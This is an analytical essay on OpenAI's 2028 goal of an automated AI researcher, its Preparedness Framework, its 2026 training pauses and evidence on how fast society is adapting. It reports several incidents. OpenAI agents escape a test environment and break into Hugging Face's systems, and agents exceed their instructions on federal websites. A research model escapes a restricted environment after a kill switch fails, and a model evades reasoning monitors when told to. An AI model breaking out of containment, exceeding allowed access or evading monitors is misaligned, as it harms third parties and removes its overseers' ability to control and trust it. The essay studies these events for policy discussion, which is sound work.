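Altman has another reason to expect gradual change, even if the technology moves fast. In India in February 2026, he said that change would come more slowly than some in the industry expect because societies "always have more inertia", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*.

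But inertia mostly delays the uses of AI that need people to cooperate. A company can't automate its accounts department until managers, auditors and software suppliers agree, but the models that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone's agreement. If AI advances quickly while society changes slowly, many of the dangers could arrive before the benefits, and before society has had time to build defences.

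### How OpenAI's position changed

Altman made his first large revision in an interview at the DealBook Summit in December 2024, when he said that AGI would "matter much less" than people expected (The New York Times, *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society*, 2024). Heath reported that he also said many of the safety concerns "actually don't come at the AGI moment". Windows Central misquoted the first remark as "it won't matter much less", which means nearly the opposite.

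Altman still expected the danger, but at a later date. According to the headline of *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Arrival of AI ‘Superintelligence’* (Spangler, 2024), he predicted that superintelligence will be "more intense than people think". In the terms of the 2023 grid, he expected a slow takeoff, with a mild AGI first and the intense part some years later.

Six months later, Altman was more confident. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought researchers' use of AI to build better AI was already a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that it isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code with no help. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that his claim was hotly debated on social media.

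Altman argued that the singularity would be gentle because people get used to things. They go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He said living through it would "feel impressive but manageable", since exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term "singularity", pictured it very differently. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break, after which nobody can predict technological progress.

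Altman is right that an exponential curve has no special point at which it takes off, but that smoothness is no reason for reassurance. A curve that doubles every week is as smooth as one that doubles every ten years, and far harder to live with. Training a nurse takes about three years, however fast AI advances. In the same essay, Altman imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. At the faster rate, AI would do 360 years' worth of research while one nurse was in training. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi objected that Altman was offering reassurance when, by default, things would "very clearly" not be fine. That prediction may be too pessimistic.

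In the essay, Altman also suggested solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, whereas in 2023 he had expected releases to help solve the safety problem. These ideas are compatible if OpenAI releases weaker systems to learn from them and holds back the strongest until it knows how to control them, but then the public gets no practice with the most dangerous step.

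In November 2025 OpenAI described two schools of thought about AI without choosing between them. According to one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so people will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work. According to the other, superintelligence will develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen. If so, ordinary regulation would achieve little, and developers would have to work closely with the governments of several countries, especially on biological weapons and self-improving AI. Whichever school is right, OpenAI wanted minimal new regulation for AI at roughly its current level.

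OpenAI still expected day-to-day life to "feel surprisingly constant." It gave the example of the Turing test, which challenges a machine to pass for a person in conversation. AI passed it and not much in the world changed. But an unchanged daily life can mean that people have adapted well or that they haven't started, even as the danger grows. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to check whether institutions are preparing, for instance whether laboratories that sell synthetic DNA have begun to screen more of their orders.

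By February 2026 Altman expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he called "stressful and anxiety-inducing" in an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He linked the speed to the technology OpenAI was already using internally. In a speech that month, transcribed in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he still called iterative deployment "a key strategic insight" and said society needs time to integrate and understand each new level of AI. He also said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence". It is hard to see how society could absorb several new levels of AI, one at a time, in a couple of years.

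His change of mind matters more for the 2023 argument than he has acknowledged. OpenAI preferred short timelines because it thought they would make takeoff slower. If it now expects a short timeline and a fast takeoff, it expects a combination that nobody at OpenAI recommended, and its main reason for hurrying no longer holds.

The company's advice has moved in that direction. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki supported an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and society's resilience could keep pace. In September Altman told Axios he suspected that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

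This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the 2023 post had already called for slowdowns at "critical junctures", even if only to give society time to adapt. Those junctures were hypothetical then, so OpenAI could support a future slowdown without slowing its own work. Altman and Pachocki now expect AI to set the pace of research within a few years, and a date in March 2028 leaves little time to build the organisation that would impose a slowdown.

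### When the 2028 target and a gradual transition are compatible

OpenAI can aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and still want a gradual transition, because the target is for what AI can do by that date and the transition depends on what people do with it afterwards. If OpenAI meets the target and superintelligence arrives at the end of 2035, the last year in Altman's December 2025 forecast, governments will have almost eight years to respond. If it arrives six months after the target, they will have time to do very little.

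The transition will be gradual only if AI improves slowly enough after March 2028 for institutions to keep up. That could happen by luck, if ideas get harder to find so quickly that even an automated laboratory makes only steady progress. OpenAI can't count on this, and its leaders seem to expect the opposite.

Otherwise, developers have to slow down on purpose. OpenAI could do this alone by giving most of the automated researcher's time to alignment, or by waiting between generations. But if rivals are only months behind and carry on, a pause by OpenAI would affect who builds the next system more than when it arrives. A slowdown would therefore have to include the other leading developers and limit the computing power they could use when it ended. People outside these companies would also need to know what the internal systems can do, so that they could ask for more time to adapt.

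None of this requires OpenAI to give up its target, but it does require equally definite commitments. OpenAI has set a date for the automated researcher but no minimum time between the systems that the researcher will help build. It could promise, for example, to give outside assessors six months with each new internal system before that system does most of the work on its successor. Keeping this promise would put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a race, so it would have good reason to ask its rivals to make the same one.

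## Safety commitments and the 2026 training pause

OpenAI has made two written commitments that could delay its automated AI researcher or stop the company from building it. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt work on certain dangerous systems until it knows how to make them safe, and its Charter requires it to stop competing with another developer in some circumstances. In the summer of 2026, a safety incident led OpenAI to pause part of its training, and it later published figures on how it used its chips under the new restrictions.

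### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

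A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level must have them during development, even if nobody outside the company will ever use it. An automated AI researcher could do all its work inside OpenAI, so the development rule is most likely to affect it.

| Self-improvement threshold | What the system can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
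| High | Help every researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024 | Meet the High standard for security |
| Critical | Carry out "fully automated AI R&D" | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The automated research intern that OpenAI is targeting for September 2026 is probably somewhere near the High threshold. OpenAI's survey implied that agents made its researchers at most about 1.7 times as productive, equivalent to giving each of them 0.7 of an extra colleague, and a good mid-career engineer might add about as much.

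### Would the 2028 researcher be Critical?

In October 2025 Pachocki said OpenAI wanted a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This is very close to the framework's definition of Critical, so on a plain reading OpenAI has set a date for crossing its own highest threshold. But the September 2026 wording describes a researcher working under human supervision, and the framework includes two more specific tests that such a system might not meet.

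One question is whether the system is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI doesn't define. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested beat the best human idea on all seven alignment problems they had in common, but nobody would call them superhuman scientists. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI never explains what distinguishes such an agent from systems that already beat people at narrow tasks. Speed and numbers make this harder to settle, because a system only as good as an average OpenAI researcher might still count as superhuman if the company could run 10,000 copies day and night.

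The other test is whether AI lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold speedup requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work if it does its share instantly, or at least 89% if it does its share ten times as fast as people. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a twofold speedup, so an AI could plausibly deliver month-long projects in March 2028 without meeting this test.

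The speed test would also give its warning very late. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speedup is a new generation every four weeks. If "several months" means four, the company would have built about four generations before it had proof, equal to a year and a half of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and relies on the superhuman scientist test for earlier warning, but it left that test undefined.

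A system that fully met the October 2025 target would probably qualify as Critical, because many copies of a researcher that needs almost no help would be superhuman under any definition that includes speed. A system that met only the September 2026 wording might not qualify. OpenAI would decide whether a system was Critical. An internal group recommends a classification, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

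*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls for independent evaluators to make this judgement. It points out that outsiders tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks but not for self-improvement. The four organisations that OpenAI invited to assess its models in November 2026 could fill this gap if the company also let them judge whether the models meet the threshold.

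### What happened when Astra reached Critical

One OpenAI model has crossed a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had crossed the threshold. It confirmed this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and released the model two days later.

Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. In that time OpenAI isolated its work on Astra more strictly, encrypted copies of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. This fits the framework, which requires OpenAI to halt only until it has specified good enough safeguards. But OpenAI also decides what is good enough, so a Critical rating may delay the automated researcher by only weeks.

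OpenAI was also late in updating its rules. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, and the post that classified Astra two weeks later linked to the April 2025 version. The same delay would be more dangerous with a self-improving system, which might be building its successor while OpenAI was still deciding on the rules.

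One of the safeguards, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is also getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model is also better at avoiding them.

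The cybersecurity threshold has been hard to apply. After the Hugging Face incident in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had rated its newest model at the time as High.

### When OpenAI must stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter addresses the risk that developers will race to AGI with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

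A two-year window starting in December 2026 ends in December 2028, nine months after OpenAI's target date for the automated researcher, so a rival on a similar schedule could already fall within it. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because METR found that AI was considerably speeding up the company's research, and Cotra's naive extrapolation from that finding reached superintelligence by about November 2027.

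OpenAI could avoid the promise by arguing that it will reach AGI first, as Altman implied when he estimated that the company would declare AGI by the end of 2026. It could also deny that the rival is safety-conscious. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

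A promise that depends on the word "AGI" is also hard to enforce when OpenAI's president calls AGI a "spiritual concept". OpenAI could replace the term with a condition that outsiders can test. For example, it could promise to stop competing if independent assessors found that a rival had an AI that could complete month-long research projects, and that the rival's safeguards were at least as good as OpenAI's.

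Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Without the condition about overall risk, the two companies could keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, even if OpenAI always stayed slightly more protective.

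### The pause of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Over the following weeks, OpenAI faced its first major test of whether it would slow down for safety.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release |
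| 7 August | Restricted work on Astra to more secure environments |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold |
| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 6 September | Repeated the March 2028 target |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the cost to frontier research was great. Each project that ran code had to show that it met the new security standard before restarting, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

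Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the training runs it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

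This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run the monitored models. A company whose computing power doubles every year gains 20% in about three months, so monitoring on this scale would be feasible even if it covered everything. Monitoring probably improves safety more than a short pause does, because it continues after training restarts.

### Where the computing power went

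OpenAI reported that in the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number of chips it allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the number it allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI published only these percentages, but they are enough to work out how it had divided its chips. If *A* is the amount that went to Astra-class models before the restrictions, and *B* the amount that went to all others, then:

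0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

*B* is therefore about 2.9 times *A*. The table shows the result for every 100 chips in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed.

| | Before the restrictions | In the week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

OpenAI's new rule took 15% of chips away from its most dangerous model, but the total number in use fell by only about 2%. Researchers told the company they had found other uses for the chips. A restriction on one model can therefore make that model safer to develop without slowing research much overall.

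The pause may still slow research somewhat, because researchers had presumably given Astra those chips for a good reason. If an hour of computing on another model was 60% as useful as an hour on Astra, moving the chips made up for only about half the lost progress. OpenAI reported where the chips went, but not how much researchers learned from using them.

OpenAI may also have lost some safety work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running Astra-class experiments were testing the new safety and security measures. If the company cut these experiments in proportion, the restrictions moved chips from safety tests to whatever researchers wanted to do next. OpenAI decided to move safety work to the secure environments first, which would have limited this effect.

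These figures cover one week and a restriction on one class of model, so they don't show that pauses in general fail. The broader measures of late July had a much larger effect. Total computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganised their work, since chips are harder to reassign when the rules cover most of their likely uses. Policies meant to slow AI progress should therefore limit the total computing power used for frontier research, or require companies to use the computing power they free up for safety. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that discussions about the pace of progress should include how best to use chips affected by new controls.

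A pause has to be long to make much difference to the 2028 date. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, a complete stop of two weeks would make that length only about 9% shorter in March 2028 than it would have been without the stop. To halve it, OpenAI would have to stop for 3.6 months. The hold on its largest planned training run could matter more than the two-week pause, because a run of that size may produce abilities that smaller ones don't.

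### Pachocki's case for slowing down

Seven weeks after the shutdown, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted these standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

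His main worry was that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking whether a model is aligned, which is to read its written reasoning. OpenAI has tried not to train models on how that reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning.

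Pachocki expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress. If he is right, forecasts based on how quickly AI improves at research could be too early, because OpenAI might have a system capable of doing the research before March 2028 but not trust it to work alone. Better monitoring would then let OpenAI automate research sooner, though better models might delay it.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". On the same day, the company repeated its March 2028 date but added that rapid RSI is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", despite the benefits of automated research.

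### Is OpenAI's position consistent?

Kahn called Pachocki's argument circular, because Pachocki's best reason for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI systems. Kahn also found it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki endorsed slowing down.

The argument about defence is circular when the danger comes from OpenAI's own systems, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, because the company can reduce that danger by creating less of it. This objection doesn't apply to dangerous systems that belong to someone else. Pachocki's most urgent example also weakens the argument. He wrote that there was a narrow window in which to use the best available models to secure critical infrastructure, which is a reason to put existing models to work quickly, and perhaps to delay the next ones until the work is done.

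The apparent contradiction about slowing down is easier to resolve. Pachocki wrote that he was describing what OpenAI has to do to keep up while others continue, not recommending much faster AI research as the right choice for researchers collectively. A fishing company can similarly favour a quota for the whole fleet and still catch as much as it can until there is one. OpenAI's position is consistent in the same way, but only if it really supports a collective slowdown.

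OpenAI's record on mandatory outside audits is mixed. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for such audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those proposals are close to what Pachocki asked for. OpenAI may have had good objections to the particular bills, and large companies often prefer one national rule to many local ones. Still, OpenAI would be more convincing if it named an audit bill it would support.

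Pachocki would reply to the demand that OpenAI stop by saying that one company can't slow the field alone. A pause by the leading company would slow the field, but only by the length of its lead. If OpenAI's closest rival is two months behind and OpenAI pauses for six months, the rival makes the next advance two months later than OpenAI would have. The delay would be longer if rivals also paused, and shorter if they hired OpenAI researchers who didn't want to wait.

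The reply is a weaker defence of taking risks that come from OpenAI itself. If its agents might break into another company, OpenAI can prevent that by not running them, whatever its rivals do. Pachocki accepts this in principle, since he promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". But OpenAI could then lose its place at the frontier, which he gives as its reason for pursuing RSI. He didn't explain which OpenAI would prioritize if it had to choose, and "as needed" leaves that decision to the company.

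"Much longer" is equally vague. The March 2028 target was almost 19 months away when Pachocki wrote. If maximum speed would become irresponsible within a year, OpenAI must either slow down before the target date or make large advances in alignment and monitoring first. It could slow down and still meet the date if the schedule had enough room. OpenAI repeated the date after the summer's delays, so either the delays set the work back little or the schedule had some room. It would help to know how much room is left, because a team with none has a strong reason to persuade itself that the next pause is unnecessary.

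### The second pause and the November proposal

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* again put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals. OpenAI paused training again within a week.

Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, in which an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed. The incident came two months after the company began tightening its research environments.

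OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again as AI developed. This is a better rule than a fixed two-week pause, because the length depends on how long the problem takes to fix. It also makes the 2028 date less certain. If a serious incident happened every two months and each one stopped training for a month, OpenAI would lose half its training time.

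OpenAI said the pause had damaged its competitive position. It still had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, although it may have done much of the work on that model before the pause.

The company could expect little help from the American government in slowing its rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told reporters in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Later that month, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump rejected "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

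On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as confidence in safety grew, and at each threshold a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. They warned that even a fully aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting.

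OpenAI suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. 凤凰网 reported that Pachocki admitted perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses much of what a model gains from reasoning. This is a serious weakness for a limit on automated research, because a model given a week to work on a problem instead of a minute could achieve far more with the same perplexity.

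Altman and Brockman also didn't explain who would enforce the limits. Even if every laboratory accepted them, OpenAI could probably still build its automated researcher by March 2028, since a system that does research about as well as people would be below any limit set for superintelligence. The limits would matter more afterwards, when OpenAI had to decide whether to let the researcher build something much smarter than itself.

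## Evidence on how fast society is adapting

In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would give the world time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Data from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of progress on each. AI spread quickly in those years, but most firms that used it had yet to see gains. Employment changed slowly, and mainly for people in their early twenties. Some laws took about a year and others more than five. By comparison, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is 18 months after it announced its research intern.

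### Do people understand what AI can do?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites surveys that put the share of American workers using AI at close to half. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed firms for the Banque de France, the central bank, between late February and early April 2026. Of the firms with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The share was 64% among the smallest firms in the survey and 83% among those with 1,000 employees or more.

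These figures are high for a technology that most people first tried in late 2022 or later, but they don't distinguish firms that use a chatbot to polish emails from firms that hand whole projects to agents. Only 31% of the French firms that used generative AI had already seen productivity gains, which is about 21% of all firms with 20 or more staff. Firms used it mainly in support functions, and 38% of firms cited a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more.

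Some of those firms are surely right. A roofing company, for example, may have little use for a language model beyond writing quotes. Others may not know what 2026 models can do, and the survey can't distinguish between the two groups.

In November 2025, OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense", and wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search. OpenAI has a commercial interest in promoting this view, but the French figures are consistent with it.

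The gap can also widen while people are learning. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year. If someone learns to hand over tasks twice as long in that year, the ratio between the length of task AI can do and the length they hand over still grows about fivefold.

Official statistics add a further delay. Statistics Canada's *Workplace artificial intelligence use* (2026) profiled people who used AI at work between September 2024 and July 2025, but it was not published until June 2026. In the meantime, METR's estimate of the time horizon of the best models had risen from about two hours to at least 12. Even policymakers who read the report immediately would have been learning how people had used much weaker models than those available by then.

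People seem to expect AI to disrupt work. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. This worry is some preparation, but it is too general to help a translation student, for example, decide whether to change course.

### How employment has changed

The best-known study of AI and jobs uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could do, relying mainly on ratings by GPT-4.

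There was no sign of widespread job losses in the sample. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would now be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

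0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

This is the source of the paper's headline figure, a shortfall of 19%. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in other occupations, and the fall in the exposed ones came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers in these jobs lost them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

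The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do the work for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished the two using Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do. They also found that employment fell for young workers in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures, and rose for experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

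People gain practical knowledge by spending years as juniors, so a firm that stops hiring juniors in 2026 may have too few experienced staff in 2036. Each firm can hope to hire experienced staff from competitors, but that won't work if the competitors have also stopped hiring juniors.

In October 2026, the Banque de France published a similar study, *Generative AI*, in which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist with their tasks. Le Monde Informatique reported in *IA générative* that the most exposed included translators, journalists and word-processing operators. It also reported that the study combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs from January 2019 to March 2026 with the central bank's survey of firms.

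| Change since November 2022 | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employment, ages 22 to 25 | −11% | +10% | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| French permanent hires, ages 21 to 29 | −28% | −7.5% | Le Monde Informatique |
| French permanent contracts ending, ages 21 to 29 | −23% | −6% | Le Monde Informatique |

The French figures look worse than the American ones, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the American study counts how many young people have jobs and the French one counts how many start and leave jobs. Suppose French firms in exposed occupations had been hiring 100 young people a month and losing 90. With hiring down 28% and departures down 23%, they would hire 72 and lose about 69. The number of young employees would still grow, by about three a month instead of ten, but someone looking for a first permanent job would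 find 28 fewer openings each month.

Exposed occupations had about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year, according to Le Monde Informatique. But the Banque de France noted in its summary that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study for the same agency, by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. Growth was weaker for younger and less educated employees.

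The Bank of Canada reported a pattern closer to the American and French ones. People looking for work in highly exposed occupations found it harder to get, while workers in those occupations lost or left their jobs about as often as others. But the bank measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so some of it must have another cause.

### Why researchers disagree about the cause

None of these researchers found mass unemployment. They disagree about whether AI explains why young people have become less likely to get certain jobs. The question is hard to settle by comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employers had been hiring unusually fast as economies recovered from the pandemic, and interest rates were rising, so hiring would probably have slowed anyway.

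Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work for a fall in early-career hiring. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. Exposure to AI and to working from home each seemed to predict the fall. When they separated the two, the effect of working from home remained and that of AI largely disappeared, according to HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*.

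The effects of AI and remote work on hiring are hard to separate because the jobs exposed to AI also tend to be the ones people can do from home. An accounts assistant can work from home and does many tasks that AI can do, whereas neither is true of a plumber. If every job were like one of these two, researchers couldn't tell from hiring data which property mattered. They have to rely on exceptions, such as bank tellers, who must be in the branch but do paperwork that AI could do. A small change in how researchers classify these jobs may therefore alter the result.

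The gap persisted when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for remote work, using data from Lambert and Schindler, and also when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. Their best evidence for an effect of AI is probably the difference between jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it assists, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference. The gap was also still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

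*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) has several weaknesses, which are listed in its own summary. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The paper presents its results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

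AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and could be well below 19%. DG Trésor concluded in June 2026 that studies couldn't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption was still modest. Its view that adoption was modest is more consistent with the survey by Genre and Parpais than it seems, because most of the firms they counted as users had not yet seen productivity gains.

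Economists also disagree about how large AI's remaining economic effects will be. Fortune (2026) described a long-running public argument between Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT whose models predict far smaller productivity gains. If Acemoglu is right, society will have less to adapt to. But a forecast based on the AI of the early 2020s would be a poor guide if automated research soon produced much better systems.

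The American shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in the 11 months from July 2025 to June 2026. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help doubled in seven months. The economy as a whole was changing far more slowly than the technology, as Altman has predicted, although the change may still feel abrupt to someone who graduated in 2026.

French firms expected this to continue. According to Genre and Parpais, they expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment, with no significant fall in their own prices. That period ends in early 2029, a year after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. Either the firms have underestimated how much AI will affect them, or AI could be doing much of OpenAI's research for a year before an ordinary French business notices much difference. Both are plausible, and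 the two would call for very different policies.

### How much regulation is in place

In 2023 OpenAI suggested some goals for the regulation: independent audits before developers release new systems, public standards for when to stop a training run, and "insight about training runs above a certain scale" for major governments.

Governments have made the most progress on the last of these, though not steadily. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

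The AI Act mostly regulates models that companies put on the European market. It might therefore not cover an automated AI researcher that OpenAI used only internally, even though it would cover the models that researcher helped build once they went on sale.

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, comes closer to addressing this problem. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials may be warned about an automated researcher without the public knowing. The law also doesn't require outside audits, and the assessors OpenAI invited in November 2026 are working by agreement with the company.

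The United States Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that the AI of that time "certainly should not have to face a 50-state patchwork" of rules. A company that operates everywhere has good reason to prefer one set of rules. But until Congress passes such a law, overriding state laws would reduce regulation.

### What fits into 18 months

| Process | Began | Ended | Length |
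|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intern claim to its target for an automated AI researcher | September 2026 | March 2028 | 18 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to the original date for most of its rules | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months |
| California's frontier AI law, from introduction to taking effect | Early 2025 | January 2026 | About a year |
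| Canadian survey of AI at work, from the last answers to publication | July 2025 | June 2026 | 11 months |

If the European Commission had proposed a law like the AI Act on the day OpenAI announced its intern, and it took as long as the AI Act did, the law would enter into force in December 2029 and most of its rules would apply from December 2031. The 63 months in the table may be too few, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some rules for high-risk uses of AI until as late as December 2027. It argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

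California's law was much faster, partly because it is much narrower. The AI Act covers products ranging from toys to software that screens job applicants, while the Californian law applies to a few developers and mainly requires them to disclose information. Californian legislators could also reuse the arguments and some of the text from a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took 23 months.

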